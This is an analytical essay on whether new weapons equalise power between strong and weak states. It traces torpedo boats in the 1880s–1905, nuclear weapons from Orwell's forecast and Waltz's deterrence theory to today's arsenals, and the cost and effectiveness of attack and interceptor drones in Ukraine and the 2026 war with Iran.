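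The Royal Navy hesitated very little over torpedo boats, although Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory might lead one to expect the world's most successful navy to resist such a change. By March 1886 it had 54 torpedo boats under construction and 19 armoured ships, according to Hansard's *Departmental Statement* for that year. The minister who presented these figures said that Britain might pause before building any more large ironclads. The navy probably accepted torpedo craft more easily because they did not force it to give up its battleships.

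### Torpedoes in battle

Torpedo craft fought in four well-known actions in East Asia. The figures below are approximate, and accounts differ on how many torpedoes the Japanese fired at Weihaiwei and Tsushima.

| Action | Attackers | Torpedoes used | Ships hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzhou, August 1884 | 2 French torpedo boats | 2, on poles | 2 wooden Chinese warships |
| Weihaiwei, February 1895 | 10 Japanese boats on one night, about 5 on the next | Perhaps 10–20 | 4 Chinese ships, including a battleship |
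| Port Arthur, February 1904 | 10 Japanese destroyers | 16 | 2 Russian battleships and a cruiser |
| Tsushima, night of 27 May 1905 | 21 Japanese destroyers and about 40 torpedo boats | Perhaps 80 | 2 old Russian battleships and 2 old cruisers |

Fuzhou was weak evidence for the Jeune École's ideas, though they made much of it. The Chinese ships lay at anchor in a river, and the French boats used the old pole torpedoes. Both ships hit by torpedoes were wooden, although Canuel writes that torpedo boats damaged modern Chinese ironclads in this war. French guns destroyed most of the rest of the Chinese squadron.

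At Weihaiwei, Japanese torpedo boats crippled the *Dingyuan*, one of two German-built Chinese battleships that Japan had no ship to match. The Chinese fleet was trapped in harbour, and the Japanese army had already captured forts on the shore. The attack is perhaps the best example of a cheap weapon equalising power, although Japan had won control of the sea five months earlier with cruisers and guns.

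The Japanese attacked Port Arthur at night, before they had declared war. They fired 16 torpedoes and hit three ships, all of which the Russians eventually repaired. That December the battleship *Sevastopol* anchored outside the harbour behind nets and a boom. Japanese torpedo craft fired roughly a hundred torpedoes at it over several nights, damaging it but not sinking it.

At Tsushima, Japanese guns sank three battleships and wrecked a fourth before dark. Torpedo boats sank the fourth and then attacked the scattered survivors through the night. Fewer than one in ten of their torpedoes hit, but all four ships they struck were lost by the end of the next day. The attackers lost three boats.

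In all four actions, the side with the torpedo craft already had the stronger fleet in the area or had struck without warning. None was a case of a weaker navy beating a stronger one in open battle, which the torpedo boat's boldest supporters had promised.

### Did the torpedo help weaker navies?

France fared badly in peacetime. In 1889 Britain adopted a *two-power standard*, which required its fleet to match the next two largest combined, and voted £21.5 million for 70 ships, including ten battleships. France's 1890 programme included 220 small torpedo boats but no money for the support ships they needed to work far from home. The programme was also more than French shipyards could build, and Britain had far more shipyards. *The Torpedo-Boat of the Future*, a newspaper article of 1885, had reported a former French officer's warning that a nation unable to replace its lost vessels must lose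 a naval war.

Britain and France nearly went to war in 1898, when a French expedition met Kitchener's army at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, soon after Omdurman. Canuel thinks French torpedo boats could have raided the English coast but not stopped Britain from supplying its troops through Egypt. France backed down. By 1914 France had four dreadnought battleships and Britain had 31. The University of Queensland's *Naval History as Intellectual History* attributes much waste and confusion in France's naval purchases to the Jeune École. Politics caused some of this, since France had at least twenty navy ministers between 1887 and 1906, and each tried to change the fleet.

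Underwater weapons did much better at keeping strong navies away from the shore. Britain used to blockade its enemies by keeping warships just outside their ports. By 1914 it thought this too dangerous and planned to close the exits from the North Sea instead. Mines were even cheaper than torpedo boats and needed no crew once they were in the water. In May 1904 Russian mines sank two of Japan's six battleships in a day. In March 1915 a single row of about twenty Turkish mines sank three British and French battleships in the Dardanelles, and the Allies gave up trying to force the strait with ships alone.

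Aube had predicted much of this in 1882, writing that in a future war the weaker fleet would refuse to fight, the stronger would also stay in port for fear of torpedoes, and the only real activity would be merciless attacks on merchant ships. The First World War at sea went largely that way, apart from a few battles. German submarines sank about 5,000 merchant ships, and Britain had to build hundreds of destroyers and other escorts to protect the rest.

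Dahl (2005), in *Net-centric before Its Time*, takes the main lesson of the Jeune École to be that people who back a new technology may be right too early. But by the time the idea worked, the weapon was no longer so cheap. A German submarine of 1914 cost £100,000 or more, about ten times as much as an 1885 torpedo boat. A dreadnought cost about £2 million, so the same money would buy only about 20 submarines. Germany also had the second-largest battle fleet in the world, so it was not a poor state with no other means of fighting.

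Britain had more submarines than Germany in 1914 but gained less from them. Germany's merchant ships soon disappeared from the oceans, while Britain could not feed itself without its merchant ships. Grivel had seen this weakness in 1869, before France had any self-propelled torpedoes. Both countries could buy submarines, but the weapon narrowed the gap between them because Britain, the richer country, had much more to lose at sea.

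Torpedoes did little to help people resist their rulers, because a torpedo boat needed a harbour, an arsenal and trained mechanics. In Chile's civil war of 1891, the rebels had the ironclads and the government had the torpedo craft. Two government torpedo gunboats, a type built to hunt torpedo boats, sank the rebel ironclad *Blanco Encalada* at anchor, the first time a self-propelled torpedo had sunk an ironclad. The government still lost the war four months later, when the rebel army captured the capital.

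## Nuclear weapons, the expensive case

Unlike torpedo boats, which the Jeune École thought would help weak navies because they were cheap, the atomic bomb was so expensive that Orwell thought it would help strong states. By his rule, the bomb should have given the great powers more control over small countries, and governments more control over their own people.

### Orwell's forecast

About ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Orwell wrote that, judging from President Truman's public remarks, making a bomb took an industrial effort that only three or four countries could manage. He expected the Soviet Union to have one within a few years, and two or three "monstrous super-states" then to divide the world between them. He thought they would probably tacitly agree never to use the bomb on one another, and would use it or threaten to use it only against people who could not retaliate.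 Large wars might end, but the outlook for "subject peoples and oppressed classes" would be "still more hopeless".

He also wrote that if the bomb had been as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock, it might have plunged the world back into barbarism, or it might have ended national sovereignty and the centralised police state. He did not say which he thought more likely.

### Nine owners, at a falling price

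Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Orwell's estimate of three or four was too low, but two states still own most of the weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the nine had about 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026, 83% of them American or Russian.

Orwell was right that the first atomic bombs were expensive. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the United States had spent $1.89 billion on the project by the end of 1945, or about $21.6 billion in 1996 prices. A large American battleship cost about $100 million at the time, so the project cost as much as about 19 battleships. The project had produced four bombs by August 1945. About 84% of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that made the uranium and plutonium, and only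 4% to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs.

Later programmes were far cheaper. South Korea's government estimated that the North had spent $1.1–3.2 billion in total on its nuclear programme, according to *Despite poverty, sanctions, North Korea nuclear program thrives with low cost labor* (The Japan Times, 2016). Experts told the newspaper that nobody could calculate the figure accurately. UPI reported that $1.1–1.5 billion of this went on the weapons and the rest on missiles. After inflation, the weapons cost between a thirtieth and a twentieth as much as the Manhattan Project. For comparison, one American attack submarine costs about $2.5 billion, according to VOA.

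North Korea saved money by paying its workers almost nothing. It also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, whereas the Americans had tried several expensive methods at once because they didn't know which would work. Even so, the programme was very expensive for such a poor country. UPI calculated that the money spent on weapons and missiles would have fed the whole population for three years.

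Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium laboratory, gave an even lower figure of $20–25 million a year in Aaj News' *Dr Abdul Qadeer Khan Discusses Nuclear Program in TV Talk Show* (2009). He also said that a bomb was ready by December 1984. Khan had reason to boast, and he probably meant only his own laboratory's budget. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) cited an estimate that Pakistan's nuclear spending had reached about $800 million a year by 2011.

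### Great powers kept the peace and lost their empires

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and never fought an open war with the United States. But the two countries supported opposite sides in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, where millions of people died. Orwell had expected a "peace that is no peace", and the phrase describes the period well.

The bomb may be only part of the reason for the long peace. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) gave two reasons: the bomb made war frighteningly destructive, and there were only two great powers, so each knew exactly whom it had to watch. Both conditions began at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

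Orwell was wrong about subject peoples. In 1945 about 750 million people, nearly a third of the world's population, lived in colonies and other dependent territories. Fewer than two million do today. Britain tested a bomb in 1952 and gave up most of its African colonies over the next sixteen years. France tested its first in the Algerian desert in 1960, while its army was fighting Algerian rebels, and Algeria became independent two years later.

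The bomb was of little use against a revolt, because guerrillas offered few targets and an empire had no wish to destroy land it wanted to keep. Threatening to use it did not work well either. In January 1954 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, seemed to threaten massive retaliation even for minor provocations. That spring Vietnamese communists besieged and captured the French base at Dien Bien Phu anyway. Waltz concludes that such a threat is credible only if the country making it has already invested heavily in the fight.

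South Africa is the best test of what Orwell said about oppressed classes, because its white minority government built six nuclear bombs while denying most of the population the vote. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, officials said they had planned to reveal the bombs in an emergency to make Western governments help them against Soviet-backed forces. Many members of the African National Congress, the main liberation movement, believed the government would have used the bombs on black Africans.

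South Africa's white government dismantled its nuclear bombs in 1990–91. White rule ended when the ANC won the first election open to all races in 1994, and the new government did not inherit any of the bombs. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, attributes the decision to disarm to the departure of Cuban troops from Angola, the end of the Soviet threat and South Africa's economic isolation. Officials also destroyed about 12,000 documents. South African History Online notes that people later saw this as an attempt to stop any future government from rebuilding the weapons.

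Orwell's fear came closest to the truth where nuclear weapons deterred other countries from helping rebels. During the Hungarian rising of 1956, Dulles assured the Soviet Union that the United States would not interfere. The risk of nuclear war was one reason the rebels did not get the foreign support that successful insurgents have usually had.

### How a small arsenal can deter a large one

Waltz distinguishes defence, which makes an attack likely to fail, from deterrence, which makes the attacker afraid of the punishment that would follow. In a conventional war, a country with 100 tanks will usually lose to one with 5,000. With nuclear weapons, the weaker country only has to convince the stronger one that it would lose more by attacking than it could gain.

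Suppose a government values a neighbouring province at 1 unit and its own capital at 100. If it thinks invading the province carries a 2% chance of losing the capital to a nuclear strike, its expected loss is 2 units, twice what it hopes to gain. The neighbour's threat can therefore deter an invasion even if the strike would probably fail. A second or third bomb adds to the danger, but the thousandth adds almost nothing.

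China in the 1970s was Waltz's main example. By one estimate he cites, it had 120–160 missiles of doubtful reliability and 80 obsolete bombers, while the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads. But the ten largest Soviet cities contained a quarter of the country's industrial capacity, and no Soviet leader could be sure that every Chinese missile would miss. Waltz thought that weak states could make nuclear threats more believably than strong ones, because a weak state might lose everything in a conventional war.

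This is why people call the bomb an equaliser. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review of Waltz's later work, quotes his claim that "a minimal deterrent deters as well as a maximal one". But the equality is narrow. Britain and France could threaten Moscow but still depended on the United States for much of their defence. Waltz also argued that great powers are strong mainly because of their resources.

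Pakistan shows how far nuclear weapons can protect a smaller country. India spent $92.1 billion on its military in 2025, many times what Pakistan spent, and the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* describes Pakistan's arsenal as widely regarded as a way to dissuade India from attacking. Yet in May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) findings reported in Russia Herald's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026). Both sides then took steps to avoid escalation. Nuclear weapons may have kept the fighting short, but they did not prevent a limited war.

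A country without nuclear weapons cannot threaten a nuclear attack, so the bomb widens the gap in power between countries that have it and those that don't. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO governments sent weapons but no troops, partly because they feared nuclear war. But nuclear weapons did not stop Egypt and Syria from attacking Israel in 1973, or Argentina from seizing the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Both attacks were on disputed territory, where the attackers could reasonably doubt that Israel or Britain would use a nuclear weapon.

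Deterrence also suggests that barbarism is the more likely answer to Orwell's question about a bomb as cheap as a bicycle. A victim can punish an attacker only if it knows who the attacker was, which is fairly easy to work out with nine owners but would be hopeless with nine million.

### Would the weapons survive an attack?

The main objection to Waltz is that a small arsenal deters nobody if an enemy can destroy it before it is used. Waltz accepted that some weapons must appear able to survive an attack, but he thought this was easy to arrange. Nuclear weapons are small enough to hide and move, and a state could add dummies. In 1962 American air commanders promised that a strike would destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but they would not guarantee 100%.

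If each of *n* weapons independently has a chance *s* of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. The table shows how quickly this chance rises with *n*.

| Weapons | Chance that at least one survives if *s* is 10% | Chance that at least one survives if *s* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
| 50 | Over 99% | 39% |

The left column of results supports Waltz, while the right column shows what better satellites and more accurate missiles could do to a small arsenal. Both columns may be too optimistic, because a spy with a list of hiding places could expose all the weapons at once. Missile defences might also stop the few that survived.

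China no longer seems content with a small force. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it had about 620 warheads in January 2026, more than twice SIPRI's estimate for 2019. It has loaded over 100 missiles into new silos and is developing an early-warning system. Kristensen and Korda think it has also placed a few warheads with its operational forces, apparently to strengthen its ability to strike back after an attack.

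A nuclear force that can reliably survive an attack is expensive. *Premeditated* (2026), a report by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, estimates that Britain spent $46 billion on its nuclear weapons in 2021–25 and Pakistan $6 billion, although Britain's arsenal is not much larger. Britain pays higher wages and is replacing its missile submarines, one of which is always at sea, where an enemy would struggle to find it. The adoption cost of nuclear weapons therefore depends heavily on how safe from attack their owner wants them to be.

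States seeking nuclear weapons are most vulnerable before they finish building them. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iraq never got a bomb, although Waltz thought the attack would only make Arab states more determined and more secretive. North Korea did get one, and has not suffered such an attack. It also has artillery within range of Seoul, which protected it while it was still building.

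Even a force that survives might go off by accident or start a war through a false alarm. Scott Sagan worried about this in his long debate with Waltz over whether more countries should have the bomb. *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a blog post about the debate, calls it unfair because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. South Africa shows that a small nuclear power can be careful. Three ministers and the head of government each had to enter part of a code before both halves of a bomb could leave the vault together. But this example offers little reassurance if the danger comes from the least careful government.

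### Why the bomb stayed rare

If North Korea could afford the bomb, dozens of richer countries could too. Most countries could not afford it in 1945, but cost cannot explain why Germany, Japan and Australia have no nuclear weapons now.

The lasting physical obstacle was *fissile material*, the enriched uranium or plutonium that explodes. South Africa had built a device by mid-1977 but lacked enough uranium for it until the second half of 1979. Its plant then made enough for about one bomb a year. Khan's team took nearly five years to get from its first enriched uranium to weapons-grade material. A state with a stolen design still has to make its own material, whereas anyone with the file of a trained AI model can copy it.

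Knowledge and equipment spread more easily. Khan had worked in the Dutch nuclear industry and knew which European firms made what he needed. When they could no longer sell to Pakistan, he bought through Kuwait, Bahrain, Singapore and other places. He said Iran and Libya later used the same suppliers. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 without having made a bomb, so buying the parts was not enough.

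The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, obliges members without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In the early 1990s inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its nuclear material. Their request for a special inspection led to North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty, according to the *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020) from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense. The treaty could not stop a determined government, but it gave others years of warning. Inspections work largely because fissile material is so hard to make, which limits the places inspectors have to look.

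Security guarantees depend much less on physics. An ally that trusts the United States to defend it has less need for its own bomb, but may want one if it loses that trust. Waltz thought doubts about American protection were the strongest reason for France to build its bomb and for Britain to keep its own. South Korea secretly began a weapons programme in the 1970s, when it feared that American troops would leave, and stopped under American pressure.

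South Korea has more than twenty nuclear reactors and a much larger economy than North Korea, and could probably make a bomb within a few years. In August 2026 its defence minister estimated that the North had 80–120 nuclear weapons, but repeated that Seoul had no plan to build any, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026). South Korea holds back because of the treaty, the consequences of breaking it and the American promise of protection. A change of government in Washington or Seoul could weaken all three.

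## Attack drones against air defence in Ukraine and the Gulf

A state that wants a nuclear bomb has to make its own uranium or plutonium, and few have managed it. Attack drones have no comparable bottleneck, because most of their parts are civilian products. Since 2022 Russia, Ukraine and Iran have built thousands of them, and in some cases millions. In 2026 Iran fired thousands at American bases and at rich Gulf states that have some of the most expensive air defences in the world.

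### How the Shahed works

The Iranian Shahed-136 is a *one-way attack drone*, an unmanned aircraft that flies into its target and explodes. *Iran's Shahed-136 One-Way Attack Drone* (Reed, 2026) describes a triangular flying wing 3.5 metres long that weighs about 200 kg. A rocket booster launches it from a rail that fits on an ordinary truck, and a small piston engine then propels it at about 185 km/h. It carries 40–50 kg of explosive, enough to wreck a fuel depot or an electricity substation.

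The crew enters the target's coordinates before launch. In flight, a computer works out the drone's position from sensors that measure changes in its speed and direction. Small errors build up over several hours, so the drone corrects them with satellite signals. The basic model has no camera and needs no pilot, but it can only hit stationary targets. Estimates of its range run from 1,000 to 2,500 km.

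Shaheds fly low and may come over the horizon late. Thomas Karako, a missile-defence specialist quoted in *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare* (Neuman and Lonsdorf, 2026), says they are not necessarily hard to kill once defenders have seen them. They are also slow, taking more than five hours to fly 1,000 km, which should make them easy targets.

Most estimates put the price of a Shahed drone at $20,000 to $50,000. Jacobin's *David and Goliath* cites an estimate as low as $4,000, about the cost of making a tractor in Iran. Russia reportedly paid Iran around $200,000 for each drone in 2022. It then built its own factory, and by 2025 its version, the Geran-2, cost about $70,000.

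Michael Horowitz, whose adoption-capacity theory appeared earlier, calls this kind of weapon *precise mass*. *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, which he wrote with Kahn, defines the term as the use of cheap, accurate and increasingly autonomous systems in large numbers. Armies used to choose between a few accurate weapons and many inaccurate ones, because guidance was expensive. A satellite-navigation receiver now costs 0.13% of what it did in 1980, according to *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025). Phone buyers paid for much of the development that lowered the price, just as merchants once paid for the railways that armies used.

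### First-person-view drones in Ukraine

Most attack drones in Ukraine are much smaller than a Shahed. A *first-person-view* (FPV) drone carries a camera and a small explosive charge. Its pilot steers it into a vehicle or a soldier while watching the camera's video through goggles or on a screen. It can fly roughly 30 km.

An FPV drone can cost as little as $400. Chiu (2026) reports in *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* that one at this price destroyed a $19 million Russian helicopter. Davis calculates that an army could build more than 130 FPV drones for the price of one Javelin, an American anti-tank missile. If only one in ten succeeded, the army would still get 13 hits.

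At the end of 2023, Ukraine planned to make about a million drones a year. Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* that Ukraine would make 8–9 million FPV drones in 2026. Russia plans to make 7.3 million this year, according to Ukrainian intelligence.

The Ukrainian defence ministry counted 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones between 1 January and 25 October 2026, or about 1,000 a day (ArmyInform, *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year*, 2026). The ministry says it has video of every strike. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that drones now account for over 95% of strikes on the battlefield (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). Ukraine has an interest in showing that its drones work. Drones' share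 of casualties may also be lower than their share of strikes, because one shell can wound several men.

At a steady rate of 8.5 million a year, Ukraine would have built about 7 million FPV drones by 25 October, or 23 for every Russian casualty. At $400 each, that is about $9,000 per casualty. This estimate is rough because it includes drones still in storage and those that hit vehicles, and because larger bomber drones caused some of the casualties.

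It also leaves out much of the cost of adopting drones. Pilots need training, and somebody has to find the targets. Firsov describes brigade and battalion commanders watching video from reconnaissance drones that shows who is moving where. Germany also paid for 50,000 drones for Ukraine from the company whose drone hit the helicopter.

Firsov says that Russian assault groups have shrunk from 30–50 men early in the war to between two and four. Such small groups struggle to take ground quickly. But Russia's FPV drones have much the same effect on Ukrainian attacks, so FPV drones have helped Ukraine hold its line more than win back territory.

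### The 2026 war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired back at Israel, American bases and the Arab states around the Gulf. The heaviest fighting lasted 39 days, until a ceasefire on 8 April. *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026) reports that fighting had resumed at a lower rate by July, and that in November President Trump was considering another campaign.

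Jalal's *DATA* counts at least 7,911 drones and missiles that Iran and its allies had fired at 13 countries and theatres by 7 April. The table combines Jalal's figures for Israel with figures for the Arab states from Long War Journal's *Iran's war against regional states*.

| Target | Drones | Missiles |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | 2,256 | 563 |
| Kuwait | 852 | 369 |
| Israel | About 765 | About 590 |
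| Saudi Arabia | About 612 | 68 |
| Qatar | 69 | 196 |

The defenders stopped most of them. In early March the UAE reported a success rate of 93% and Qatar 97%, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon moves into the era of affordable mass*. Outsiders cannot easily check these official figures. NDTV's *In Numbers* reports that the UAE's rate fell to about 88% on 9 and 10 March and its defence ministry stopped publishing it after 11 March.

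Even if air defences had stopped 93% of the 2,256 drones aimed at the UAE, about 160 would have got through. One drone killed six American service members at an operations centre in Kuwait. Another reportedly destroyed a $300 million radar in Bahrain. Qatar's state energy company stopped producing liquefied natural gas at its main plant after a drone attack on 2 March.

The defence also used up a large share of America's best interceptors. The *Patriot* is a ground-launched missile that can hit aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. The number in stock is secret, so analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, estimated it from budget documents and reported use. They put the pre-war stock at 2,330 and the number used by the ceasefire at 1,060–1,430, according to The Kyiv Independent's *War in Iran has used up half of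 US Patriot and THAAD*. By late July, 759–827 were left, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. In November, CSIS still put the loss at about two-thirds, according to NEWSru.co.il's *CSIS* (2026).

Ballistic missiles, which cost far more than Shaheds, did the most to deplete the Patriot supply, although people often blame cheap drones. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* concludes that American forces rarely fired Patriots at Shaheds, although the Gulf states may have done so in the first days. Against drones, the defenders mostly used helicopters, fighter aircraft and air-to-air missiles. Jacobin writes that the United States frequently fired Patriots at Shaheds, but CSIS is probably right, because firing one Patriot at each drone sent against the UAE alone would have used almost the whole American stock.

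### What it costs to stop a Shahed

The *cost-exchange ratio* is what the defender spends to stop one attack, divided by what the attack costs. A ratio above 1 means the defender spends more than the attacker. If a $4 million Patriot missile stops a $35,000 Shahed drone, the ratio is 4,000,000 ÷ 35,000, or about 114.

Interceptors sometimes miss, so crews may fire more than one at each target. American crews normally fire at least two Patriots, according to Jacobin. The table shows the price ratio between interceptors and a $35,000 Shahed, for one shot and for two. The Ukrainian interceptors are small drones that chase the Shahed and ram it or explode beside it. The cheapest costs $1,000, according to *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026), and others cost up to about $5,000.

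| Interceptor | Price | Ratio, one shot | Ratio, two shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | $4 million | 114 | 229 |
| AIM-120 air-to-air missile | $1.03 million | 29 | 59 |
| Coyote, an American interceptor drone | $125,000 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| Merops, a cheaper American one | $15,000 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone, upper price | $5,000 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone, lower price | $1,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

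Ukraine could send seven $5,000 interceptors after each Shahed without spending more than the Shahed cost. So a defender doesn't have to spend more than the attacker, and in early 2026 the Gulf states were doing so partly because they had too few cheap interceptors. The prices are uncertain, though. Reed gives the Coyote's price only as "tens of thousands" of dollars, and none of these figures includes the radars and crews that an interceptor needs.

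### Targets, budgets and factories

Whether Iran gains when a defender fires a Patriot at a Shahed depends on where the Shahed was going. Defense One calls the exchange a huge win for Iran, and analysts often treat a high cost ratio as proof that the defender is losing. But suppose the Shahed has an 80% chance of hitting its target if nobody stops it. Firing a $4 million missile then saves money whenever the target is worth more than $5 million, since 80% of $5 million is $4 million. The radar in Bahrain was well above that threshold, as it was worth $300 million, or 75 Patriots.

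The two sides' budgets also matter. At $35,000 each, the drones fired at the UAE cost about $79 million. Firing one Patriot missile at each would have cost $9 billion, or about 1% of annual US military spending. The United States spends more than a hundred times as much on its military as Iran does, so it could afford a bad cost ratio for some time.

Manufacturers could not make the missiles quickly, however, even with enough money. Lockheed Martin made about 600 Patriot missiles in 2025, and at that rate it would need nearly four years to make 2,256. It plans to reach 2,000 a year by 2030. CSIS estimates that a new order now takes about 52 months to complete, including the time Congress needs to approve the money. A Patriot is therefore worth more to its owner in wartime than its price, because a commander who fires it at a drone may not have it when a ballistic missile arrives.

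Estimates of Iran's drone output differ about fiftyfold. Reed gives more than 200 Shaheds a month, while Jacobin cites a capacity of up to 120,000 a year. At Reed's rate, Iran would need eleven months to replace the drones it fired at the UAE. Russia's production is better documented. Its forces had fired well over 57,000 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine by late 2025, and Horowitz and Kahn report that Russia aims to build up to 1,000 a day.

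### Bombing the launchers

A defender can also destroy drones before launch. In the war's first four days, Iran launched over 500 ballistic missiles and at least 2,000 drones. According to CSIS, drone launches had fallen by 83% and missile launches by 90% after a week.

American and Israeli air strikes probably explain much of this drop, but Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Neuman and Lonsdorf that Iran may also have changed its tactics. Janes, which publishes military intelligence, found that Iran kept firing about nine ballistic missiles a day at the UAE from the third day to 17 March, with no apparent decline.

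American strikes also became much cheaper as the war went on. The US began with long-range missiles such as the JASSM, which costs $2.6 million and lets an aircraft stay far from enemy air defences. Once those defences were mostly gone, pilots could fly closer and drop guided bombs that cost less than $100,000 and carry the same 1,000 lb payload. By the fourteenth day, long-range weapons made up less than 1% of the munitions used.

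If a $100,000 bomb destroys a store of 100 Shaheds, the attacker has paid $1,000 for each drone, no more than Ukraine pays for its cheapest interceptor. Only a country that can control the sky over its enemy's territory has this option. The United States could do that over Iran because it had spent decades buying expensive aircraft. Ukraine can't do it over Russia, so it depends heavily on shooting drones down.

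### Ukraine's interceptors and Russia's jet engines

Ukraine needed a cheap defence sooner than the Gulf states did, because it was firing its Western missiles at Russia's Shahed drones faster than its allies could replace them. Ukrainian soldiers shot at the drones with machine guns mounted on trucks, jammed their satellite signals or sent false ones. Reed writes that jamming and false signals already defeat most of the drones in large attacks at almost no cost per drone. Russia responded with antennas that resist jamming and with new ways of guiding the drones.

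Meduza (2026) describes how Ukraine next built electric interceptor drones to stop Shaheds. Microphones picked up the buzz of a Shahed's piston engine and showed which way it was heading, while radars and cameras also tracked it. An operator then launched an interceptor towards it. In the last stage of the flight, the interceptor's onboard computer recognised the target on camera and took over the steering, so operators needed less skill. By 2026 Ukraine was making about 1,000 interceptors a day, and it said it was shooting down about 90% of the Shaheds.

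Russia responded with a faster drone, the Geran-3, which it received in early 2025. It is essentially a Geran-2 with a small Chinese jet engine. It flies at 300–350 km/h, about twice as fast as the Geran-2, but has a shorter range and a smaller warhead. It covers 50 km in about nine minutes, compared with about 18 for the Geran-2, so defenders have half as long to respond. An interceptor slower than its target also has to start ahead of it, because it cannot catch up from behind.

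Russia has since fielded more advanced jet drones. Vladimir Putin said in September 2026 that Ukraine had no "antidote" to them, but Meduza reports that Ukraine has already shown it can shoot them down. Meduza adds that doing so on a large scale could cost billions. Much of the evidence comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which has a stake in the war, though photographs of wreckage broadly support it.

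The new drones cost several times as much as the old ones. If one cost $210,000, three times the 2025 price of a Geran-2, a Patriot missile would cost 19 times as much as the drone it stopped, rather than 57 times. Ukraine would still be worse off than when a $5,000 interceptor could stop a drone, but Russia could build fewer drones for the same money. Torpedo boats and the destroyers that hunted them became more expensive in much the same way.

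### LUCAS, the American copy

The United States copied the Shahed to make the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, or LUCAS, which costs about $35,000. LUCAS went through the Pentagon's buying process in eighteen months, and American forces first used it in the opening attacks of 28 February 2026. Unlike the basic Shahed, it can recognise particular kinds of military equipment with a camera, according to Defense One.

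LUCAS has a range of about 800 km and carries 40 lb (18 kg) of explosive, less than half as much as the Shahed. By CSIS's figures, it delivers explosive for about $875 a pound, compared with $2,600 for a JASSM and less than $100 for a guided bomb. The drone is therefore cheap compared with a long-range missile, but expensive for bombing a country whose air defences have collapsed. The comparison excludes the cost of the aircraft that carry the bombs and missiles.

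American forces did not have enough LUCAS drones to match Iran's attacks. Horowitz and Kahn write that the United States spends less than 0.5% of its defence budget on precise mass. Dara Massicot of the Carnegie Endowment told Neuman and Lonsdorf that American planners had held many conferences and workshops on cheap drones, yet bases in the Gulf still lacked simple defences against them. Two weeks into the war, Trump turned down Ukraine's offer of help, although the Pentagon was reportedly in talks to buy Ukrainian interceptors.

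This slow start fits Horowitz's older argument that successful armed forces find it hard to change. However, the United States copied the Shahed quickly, which counts against that argument. A large military may find it much easier to buy a cheap drone than to reorganise hundreds of bases to defend against one.

### Do drones transform war?

The political scientist Stephen Biddle thinks people exaggerate the effects of new weapons. In *Back in the Trenches*, a 2023 article for Foreign Affairs, he argued that the war in Ukraine looked much like earlier ones. Tank losses were heavy, but armies had suffered comparable losses in the world wars. Attacks succeeded in some places and failed in others even though the weapons were largely the same. Biddle attributed the difference to how well the armies used cover, spread out and combined different kinds of troops.

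Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and two colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022). They treated air warfare as a contest between attackers who try to hide their aircraft and defenders who try to find them. They argued that drones in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh did well mainly against old or badly organised air defences. They also argued that using drones well takes skilled people, electronic warfare and other support, so drones do not make weak countries equal to strong ones.

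Both works came out before Ukraine and Russia were making FPV drones by the million. Calcara and colleagues wrote mostly about larger, reusable drones, which cost millions of dollars and which no army could afford to lose every day. Defenders shoot down most Shaheds, as the paper's argument would predict, but Russia can still do a lot of damage if only one in ten gets through.

Davis offers the fullest reply. He begins with a model that the engineer Frederick Lanchester developed during the First World War. If every soldier can shoot at every enemy, a force's strength grows with the square of its size, because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more men. A force of 200 then matches a force of 100 whose soldiers are four times as effective. Commanders should therefore concentrate their troops.

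Drones behave more like the anti-ship missiles studied by Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer. They arrive in groups, and the defenders can stop only so many at once. If a base can shoot down 80 drones in one attack, 20 get through when the enemy sends 100 and 40 get through when it sends 120, so sending 20% more drones doubles the hits. Hughes concluded that a fleet facing such attacks may do better to spread out, since a weaker opponent could otherwise destroy a few powerful ships before they fired back.

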